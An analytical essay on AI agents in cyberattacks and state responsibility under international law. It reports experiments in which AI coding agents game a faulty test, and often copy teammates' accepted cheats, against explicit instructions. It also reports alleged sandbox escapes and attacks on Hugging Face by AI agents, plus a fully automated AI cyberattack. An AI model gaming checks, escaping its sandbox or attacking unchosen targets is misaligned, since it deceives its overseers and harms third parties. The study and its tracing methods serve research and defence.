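Vaid, at Harvard Business School, tested what happens when AI agents can see one another's work. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. He gave them programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that correct code would fail it, and forbade them to get round the test. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing, or by stopping to report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass. In most of the team experiments, agents had a shared record of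 what their teammates had submitted and whether it had passed the automatic check.

The results below come from several of the experiments, all with the same OpenAI model.

| What the AI agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, with a note that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
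| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 AI agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that the agents may treat acceptance as permission, or that they may learn from the record which method works, since every correct solution failed the faulty test. The second possibility better explains why so many agents copied a cheat that the reviewer had rejected. A supervisor who uses AI agents to check one another should therefore consider keeping rejected work out of the shared record, though Vaid has not yet tested this.

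In these experiments, the audit note comes closest to punishing one agent as a warning to others. It cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. But agents could also learn from the same line that the check's verdict had changed, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop was due to the penalty.

Vaid also built networks of 256 AI agents, planting one cheater and 64 honest members in each. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. Warnings from the honest members held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent when they stayed silent. The timing of a warning mattered in smaller teams, where 20 percent cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label in the record, but 82 percent did if it was already marked as accepted.

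Starting afresh also reduced cheating. AI agents that had seen a cheat accepted and then moved on to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. Replacing an agent can therefore still work as a remedy, because the new agent has not seen the bad example.

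These numbers depend heavily on the setting and the model. In one later experiment, the same OpenAI model cheated 44 percent of the time when it could see no accepted cheat, far above the 4 percent in the table. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another group found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most of the experiments he planted the first cheat himself. The results still pose a serious problem for screening, because testing one AI agent alone would have missed most of the cheating.

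### The developer as a third party

A state and a hacker can usually keep their dealings private, but when the hacker uses a commercial AI model, the model's developer can often see the work and stop it. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. Cutting off access to the model also takes away much of the operator's skill, which a web host can't do by taking a hacker's servers offline.

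The developer also shapes what an AI agent will agree to do. Anthropic reports that in a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that would have drawn the security forces to them. Human proxies also refuse orders, but for their own reasons, whereas Claude's refusal reflected its training by a company that had no part in the operation.

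Governments can use this position. CEPA, a Washington think tank, proposes that they agree in advance when a provider may suspend an AI agent or revoke its access, and that public authorities take the lead beyond those limits. Governments can also order a provider to cut off access. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a US export-control directive in 2026 that required Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled the models for every customer. A foreign group that had built its operations on those models would have suddenly lost access to them.

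However, the developer does not see every operation. In the spring of 2026 a lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign using stolen API keys, the codes that give paying customers' software access to a model. The activity looked like that of the keys' rightful owners. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media, and got into at least 14. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used an openly available model against Ukrainian targets. It reached the model through Hugging Face, an American company that hosts such models and could have cut off the group's access. A group that runs a downloaded model on its own computers depends on neither the developer nor a host.

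## Who answers for a proxy's attack, and who for an AI agent's

### When hackers' acts count as a state's own

The rules on when a state answers for hackers outside its government come mainly from the Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under the Articles, a state is responsible for an act that counts as its own and breaks one of its obligations, such as the duty not to intervene in another state's affairs. Lawyers call the first condition attribution. This legal attribution differs from technical attribution, which traces an attack to particular people or machines, and from political attribution, in which one government publicly blames another.

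Chatham House identifies four articles that matter for hackers:

- Article 4 covers state organs, such as an army or an intelligence service. The GRU is an organ of the Russian state, so Russia answers for what its hacking units do.
- Article 5 covers outsiders whom national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, for example a private company that provides public security.
- Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.
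- Article 11 covers acts that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. Praise is not enough. In 2017 President Putin spoke of a "theoretical possibility" that patriotic hackers had interfered in US elections, which probably did not amount to adoption.

Most proxies could fall only under Article 8, and two international courts have disagreed about how much control it requires. In the Nicaragua case (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States would be responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels it supported against Nicaragua's government, only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) lists what fell short of that standard: financing, organising and equipping a group, selecting its targets, and planning an operation as a whole. In the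 Tadić case (1999), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted "overall control" of an organised armed group, which does not require proof that the state directed each act. The Commission's commentary on the Articles follows the stricter "effective control" test.

The choice of test can decide a case. If the GRU directed Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, as US prosecutors allege, the overall control test might make Russia responsible for everything the group did. Under the effective control test, a victim would need evidence that the GRU controlled the particular attack.

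In a passage that Mannan quotes, Maurer used these tests to separate two of his categories, placing delegation above the threshold of effective and overall control and orchestration below it. A state would therefore normally answer for an attack it delegated, but not for one it orchestrated or tolerated. Maurer judged the legal standards "so high that they are unlikely to be useful for most situations" that political leaders face. The i-Soon case supports his judgment. When the company hacked first and looked for a buyer later, no ministry had given it instructions, and a ministry that bought the stolen data in secret was not publicly adopting the theft.

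Governments have barely tested the rules. According to Chatham House, no state has explicitly tied a public accusation of hacking to a breach of international law. Some states lack evidence they could show, and some want to keep their own hacking options open. By holding back, they also give up a clear legal basis for countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful but that a victim state may take to make the responsible state stop.

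### Due diligence and Maurer's advice

Because control is hard to prove, Maurer saw growing interest in due diligence, a state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states. The main source of this duty is the Corfu Channel case (1949), which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning.

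A victim of hacking who relies on this duty must prove that the host state knew about the hacking and failed to act, which is usually easier than proving that it controlled the hackers. But the host state is then responsible only for failing to act, and Mannan points out that a state behind the attack could still escape responsibility for the attack itself. States also disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. Chatham House finds that most states with published positions think it does, while the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not regard it as customary law. States also haven't settled whether the host must actually know about the hackers or whether it is enough that it should have known. Chatham House expects the duty to have little practical effect on Russia, which has shown no sign of investigating the cybercrime that comes from its territory.

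To influence other countries' proxies in the meantime, Maurer proposed a mix of diplomatic, informational, military, economic and law enforcement tools. He also advised states to control proxies at home more tightly, but this makes a state's involvement harder to deny and can make it legally responsible for what the proxies do. Under the effective control test, a government that pays hackers and asks no questions is in a better legal position than one that approves every target. A binding duty of due diligence would reduce this advantage, provided that a state could not avoid the duty by choosing not to know what its proxies were doing.

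### One attack, three relationships

To see what changes when software carries out the attack, suppose that someone in state A instructs an AI agent to copy documents from state B's defence ministry. The agent looks for a way in through a company that also runs a hospital's network. While trying passwords there, it locks the hospital out of its patient records, though nobody chose the hospital as a target. No court has ruled on such a case, so any answer about who is responsible has to be inferred from existing rules.

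Suppose that a military unit of state A runs the AI agent. States are moving in this direction. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* quotes an American strategy of March 2026 in which the government promises to use AI agents for "network defense and disruption". The AI agent takes the place of the contractor, so this version corresponds to delegation. But the unit is a state organ and the AI agent is not a separate legal person, so Article 4 applies. State B must prove that the unit ran the AI agent, but it need not prove that anyone directed it towards the hospital. Nayak and colleagues argue that attribution does not depend on whether a person or a machine carried out the act. Under Article 7, a state also answers for organs that exceed their authority, so A could not defend itself by saying that it never told the agent to go there. State B would still have to show that the disruption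 broke one of A's obligations. Had A hired a human contractor, B would probably have had to meet the harder test in Article 8, so A loses some legal protection by using its own software instead.

In the version that matches orchestration, state A gives a sympathetic group a capable model and the computing power to run it. Article 8 applies, so B must prove that A instructed the group to carry out this operation, or directed or controlled it. Supplying the model and the computing power is not enough to make A responsible, just as supplying money and equipment was not enough in Nicaragua. Even if B can prove that A ordered the theft from the ministry, A can reply that it did not direct anything at the hospital. Article 7 doesn't help B, because it doesn't cover outside groups. B may do better to complain about the support itself. In Nicaragua, the court found that the United States had broken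 the ban on intervention by arming and training the contras, even though it was not responsible for the contras' abuses.

Computing power differs from a rifle because A, if it hosts the model, may be able to read the group's requests and cut off the service at any moment. B could argue that this is effective control. That argument would be fairly good if A's officials watched the operation and approved its steps, but weak if they merely could have stopped it. Chatham House notes that some writers want a looser test because today's hackers can buy their tools cheaply and need no state to supply them. A group that runs its AI agent on a government's computers depends on a state, but in the Nicaragua case, the court did not accept dependence alone as control.

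In the version that matches sanctioning, criminals run the AI agent from A's territory and the government ignores them. B must rely on due diligence and prove that A knew, or perhaps should have known, about the criminals and did less than it reasonably could. It matters less that nobody chose the hospital, because B's complaint is that A tolerated the group. However, A may truthfully reply that it learned of this attack only after it was over. An AI agent that makes several requests a second leaves little time for a warning to reach the police, so B's best evidence would be earlier attacks that A ignored.

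B may also have more than one state to complain to. The criminals might live in A, rent access to a model from a company in C and attack through servers in D. If C knows what is happening, C could have the same duty, and the company might be able to stop the AI agent much faster than A's police.

Prosecuting an individual for the damage to the hospital would be difficult in all three versions. The International Criminal Court can try people without attributing their acts to a state, but it generally needs proof of what they knew or intended. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, explain why a commander's awareness of risk may not be enough. In the Blaškić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber required information that actually put a superior on notice of offences. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty is broader,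 covering what military commanders "should have known". But an AI agent may do the damage before producing any information that would alert its commander.

### Foreseeability and the target nobody chose

Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued in March 2026 that international law should rely less on what a state intended and more on effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability. A state that releases an AI system without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision would answer for harm it could have expected. His example is the Stuxnet malware, which was built to attack particular industrial controls but spread well beyond them. He would also hold the state responsible when an outsider tampers with the AI system by a well-known method, and would excuse it only if nobody could reasonably have anticipated the manipulation.

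This approach handles the hospital case well. State A did not need to foresee damage to that particular hospital, only that an AI agent searching for a way into a ministry might damage other networks. The system's unpredictability would then be a reason for more caution, not an excuse. But foreseeability only determines which consequences a state answers for once the act has been attributed to it. It helps B most if the military unit ran the operation, and much less if the sympathetic group or the criminals did, because then the difficulty is connecting A to the operation at all.

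A California lawsuit raises a similar question about OpenAI. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had allegedly tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, which were made under state law. Similar incidents at other companies may make foreseeability easier to prove in future cases. *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Geller, 2026) traced Google's incidents to the same test-environment defects that had affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

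### Separate findings and a possible loophole

Malik and colleagues propose establishing three things separately after an attack: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. They tried this on past operations, including NotPetya, destructive malware that caused an estimated $10 billion in damage in 2017. They consider it settled which state's system acted, because a US indictment linked the malware to six GRU officers, but they found no public record of who authorised it to spread beyond Ukraine.

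Separating the findings is useful because evidence may identify a state without showing anything about an individual commander. But Malik and colleagues require a documented authorisation record for the second finding, and a government is unlikely to publish one. Article 4 does not require such a record, so if the GRU released NotPetya, Russia answers for it even if nobody ever finds the order. The second and third findings should therefore be used to help identify responsible people, not as extra conditions for holding the state responsible.

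They also want governments to notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising such a deployment, since a government knows who gave the order even when outsiders cannot find out. Of the six bodies they examined, at most one could lawfully receive the notice today.

Nayak and colleagues, who include several of the same people, drafted treaty text under which a state answers for what an autonomous system does within the limits of its authorisation. The state would escape responsibility if it could show that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits and that the system had scored above a threshold for human control. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how well the state can understand, predict, override and audit the system, and how much time it has to intervene. With their illustrative values, the threshold is

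0.7 × *π* + 0.28,

where *π* is the probability that the most civilian-looking target on the list is in fact civilian.

Suppose state A lists only military targets, so that *π* is 0.2. The formula then gives a threshold of 0.42. Nayak and colleagues score Stuxnet at 0.44, so a system under no more human control than Stuxnet would pass. If that system then strayed beyond its programmed limits and hit a hospital, A would have a defence that it lacks under Article 4. Nayak and colleagues warn that passing the threshold does not prove that a system is lawful, but the only test in their draft treaty is the score. Unless Article 4 continued to apply alongside it, the treaty could weaken existing law in cases like this one, where nobody chose the target.

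### Tracing an AI agent to its owner

All these rules require someone to find out who ran the AI agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this when the agent uses a model hosted by a company. The victim of an attack can't see which customer account is behind it, and the company, which sees its customers' requests, can't see what happens outside its own systems. To trace the account, an authorised investigator places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read, such as an unusual reference code in a message. The investigator then asks the company to search its records for that signal within a short period.

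An attacker can filter out an odd code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use content that the AI agent needs for its task as a signal, such as a web page's combination of subject, layout and style. An attacker who removes or rewrites that content also makes the agent worse at its job. In the researchers' tests, the simple codes worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and the subtler signals kept working when someone did.

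The method would have been useful to Hugging Face. Chocron and colleagues report that the attack traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source, and that the connection emerged only when the two companies' investigations met. In the invented case, the method would help most against criminals who rent a commercial model. It would not help if state A hosts the model for the sympathetic group, because the suspect would then effectively be the one who must search the records. The method does not cover models that run entirely on the attacker's own computers. Even a successful search identifies only an account, which may belong to someone whose access codes the attacker stole.

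### Whether a state should hand over the decision at all

A state could accept full responsibility for an AI agent and still be wrong to use it. Simon Chesterman, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Autonomy* (2020), uses the treatment of mercenaries as a guide to the morality of outsourcing force to machines. Better attribution would not settle whether using the agent was wrong, because it only identifies who is responsible once the harm has happened.

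States have limited some outsourcing to people. A 1989 convention forbids its parties to recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries, though Mannan notes that cyber proxies can fall outside it. A UN working group is drafting rules for private military companies that would also cover cyberspace, but Chatham House thinks a binding agreement is some way off.

The moral objection is strongest for operations that could kill, such as an attack on a hospital or a power grid. It is weaker for the theft of emails, where the main question is whether the theft is justified, not whether a person or a machine carries it out. The calculations by Nayak and colleagues also support the objection in the gravest cases. When the targets are wholly civilian, the threshold rises to 0.98, and even the hypothetical well-governed system scores only 0.91.

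### Do AI agents make attacks deniable?

Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that identity and accountability become harder to trace when a few people run many AI agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, about 17,000 people ran more than 1.5 million accounts. They also warn that AI agents can produce false signals that mislead investigators, although they accept that existing attribution methods can still work.

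A case from November 2026 shows that automated attacks can leave plenty of evidence. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported the findings of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The attackers' system compared widely used software before and after a security update, identified the weakness the update had fixed, wrote code to exploit it and ran the attack without human involvement. According to Otto, such tools give up stealth for speed and leave "noisy forensic traces". Investigators found victims' data on a server the attackers used, much of it pointing to French media, entertainment and education websites.

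Yet Google named no group or state. It linked the operation to Russian speakers because of Russian-language comments in the code, which someone else could have planted. The traces showed in detail how the attack worked but gave almost no evidence of whether a government had ordered, supported or tolerated it. Investigators also had these traces only because they detected the operation, and they might never have detected a quieter one.

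AI agents may remove some of the best evidence of a state's role in an attack, though they don't make attacks untraceable. In the Yahoo and i-Soon cases, that evidence concerned dealings between officials and hackers. If an operation needs fewer people, fewer can leak documents, talk to investigators or travel to a country that will arrest them. An AI agent's logs and what its developer can see of its work can make up for some of this loss. But the attackers in Google's case combined models from leading developers with models on their own machines, so a developer would probably have seen only part of the operation.

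A state that wants deniability would therefore do better to tolerate a group that runs its own models than to have a military unit use AI agents. If investigators identified the unit, Article 4 would make the state responsible, however independently the software had acted.

A victim may be able to respond before anyone establishes who is responsible. Chatham House explains that under the plea of necessity, a state may act against a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest without attributing the attack to another state. In principle, state B could use this plea to justify shutting down a foreign server from which an unidentified AI agent was attacking its hospitals, but only if B had no other way to protect itself and its response did not seriously harm another state's essential interests.
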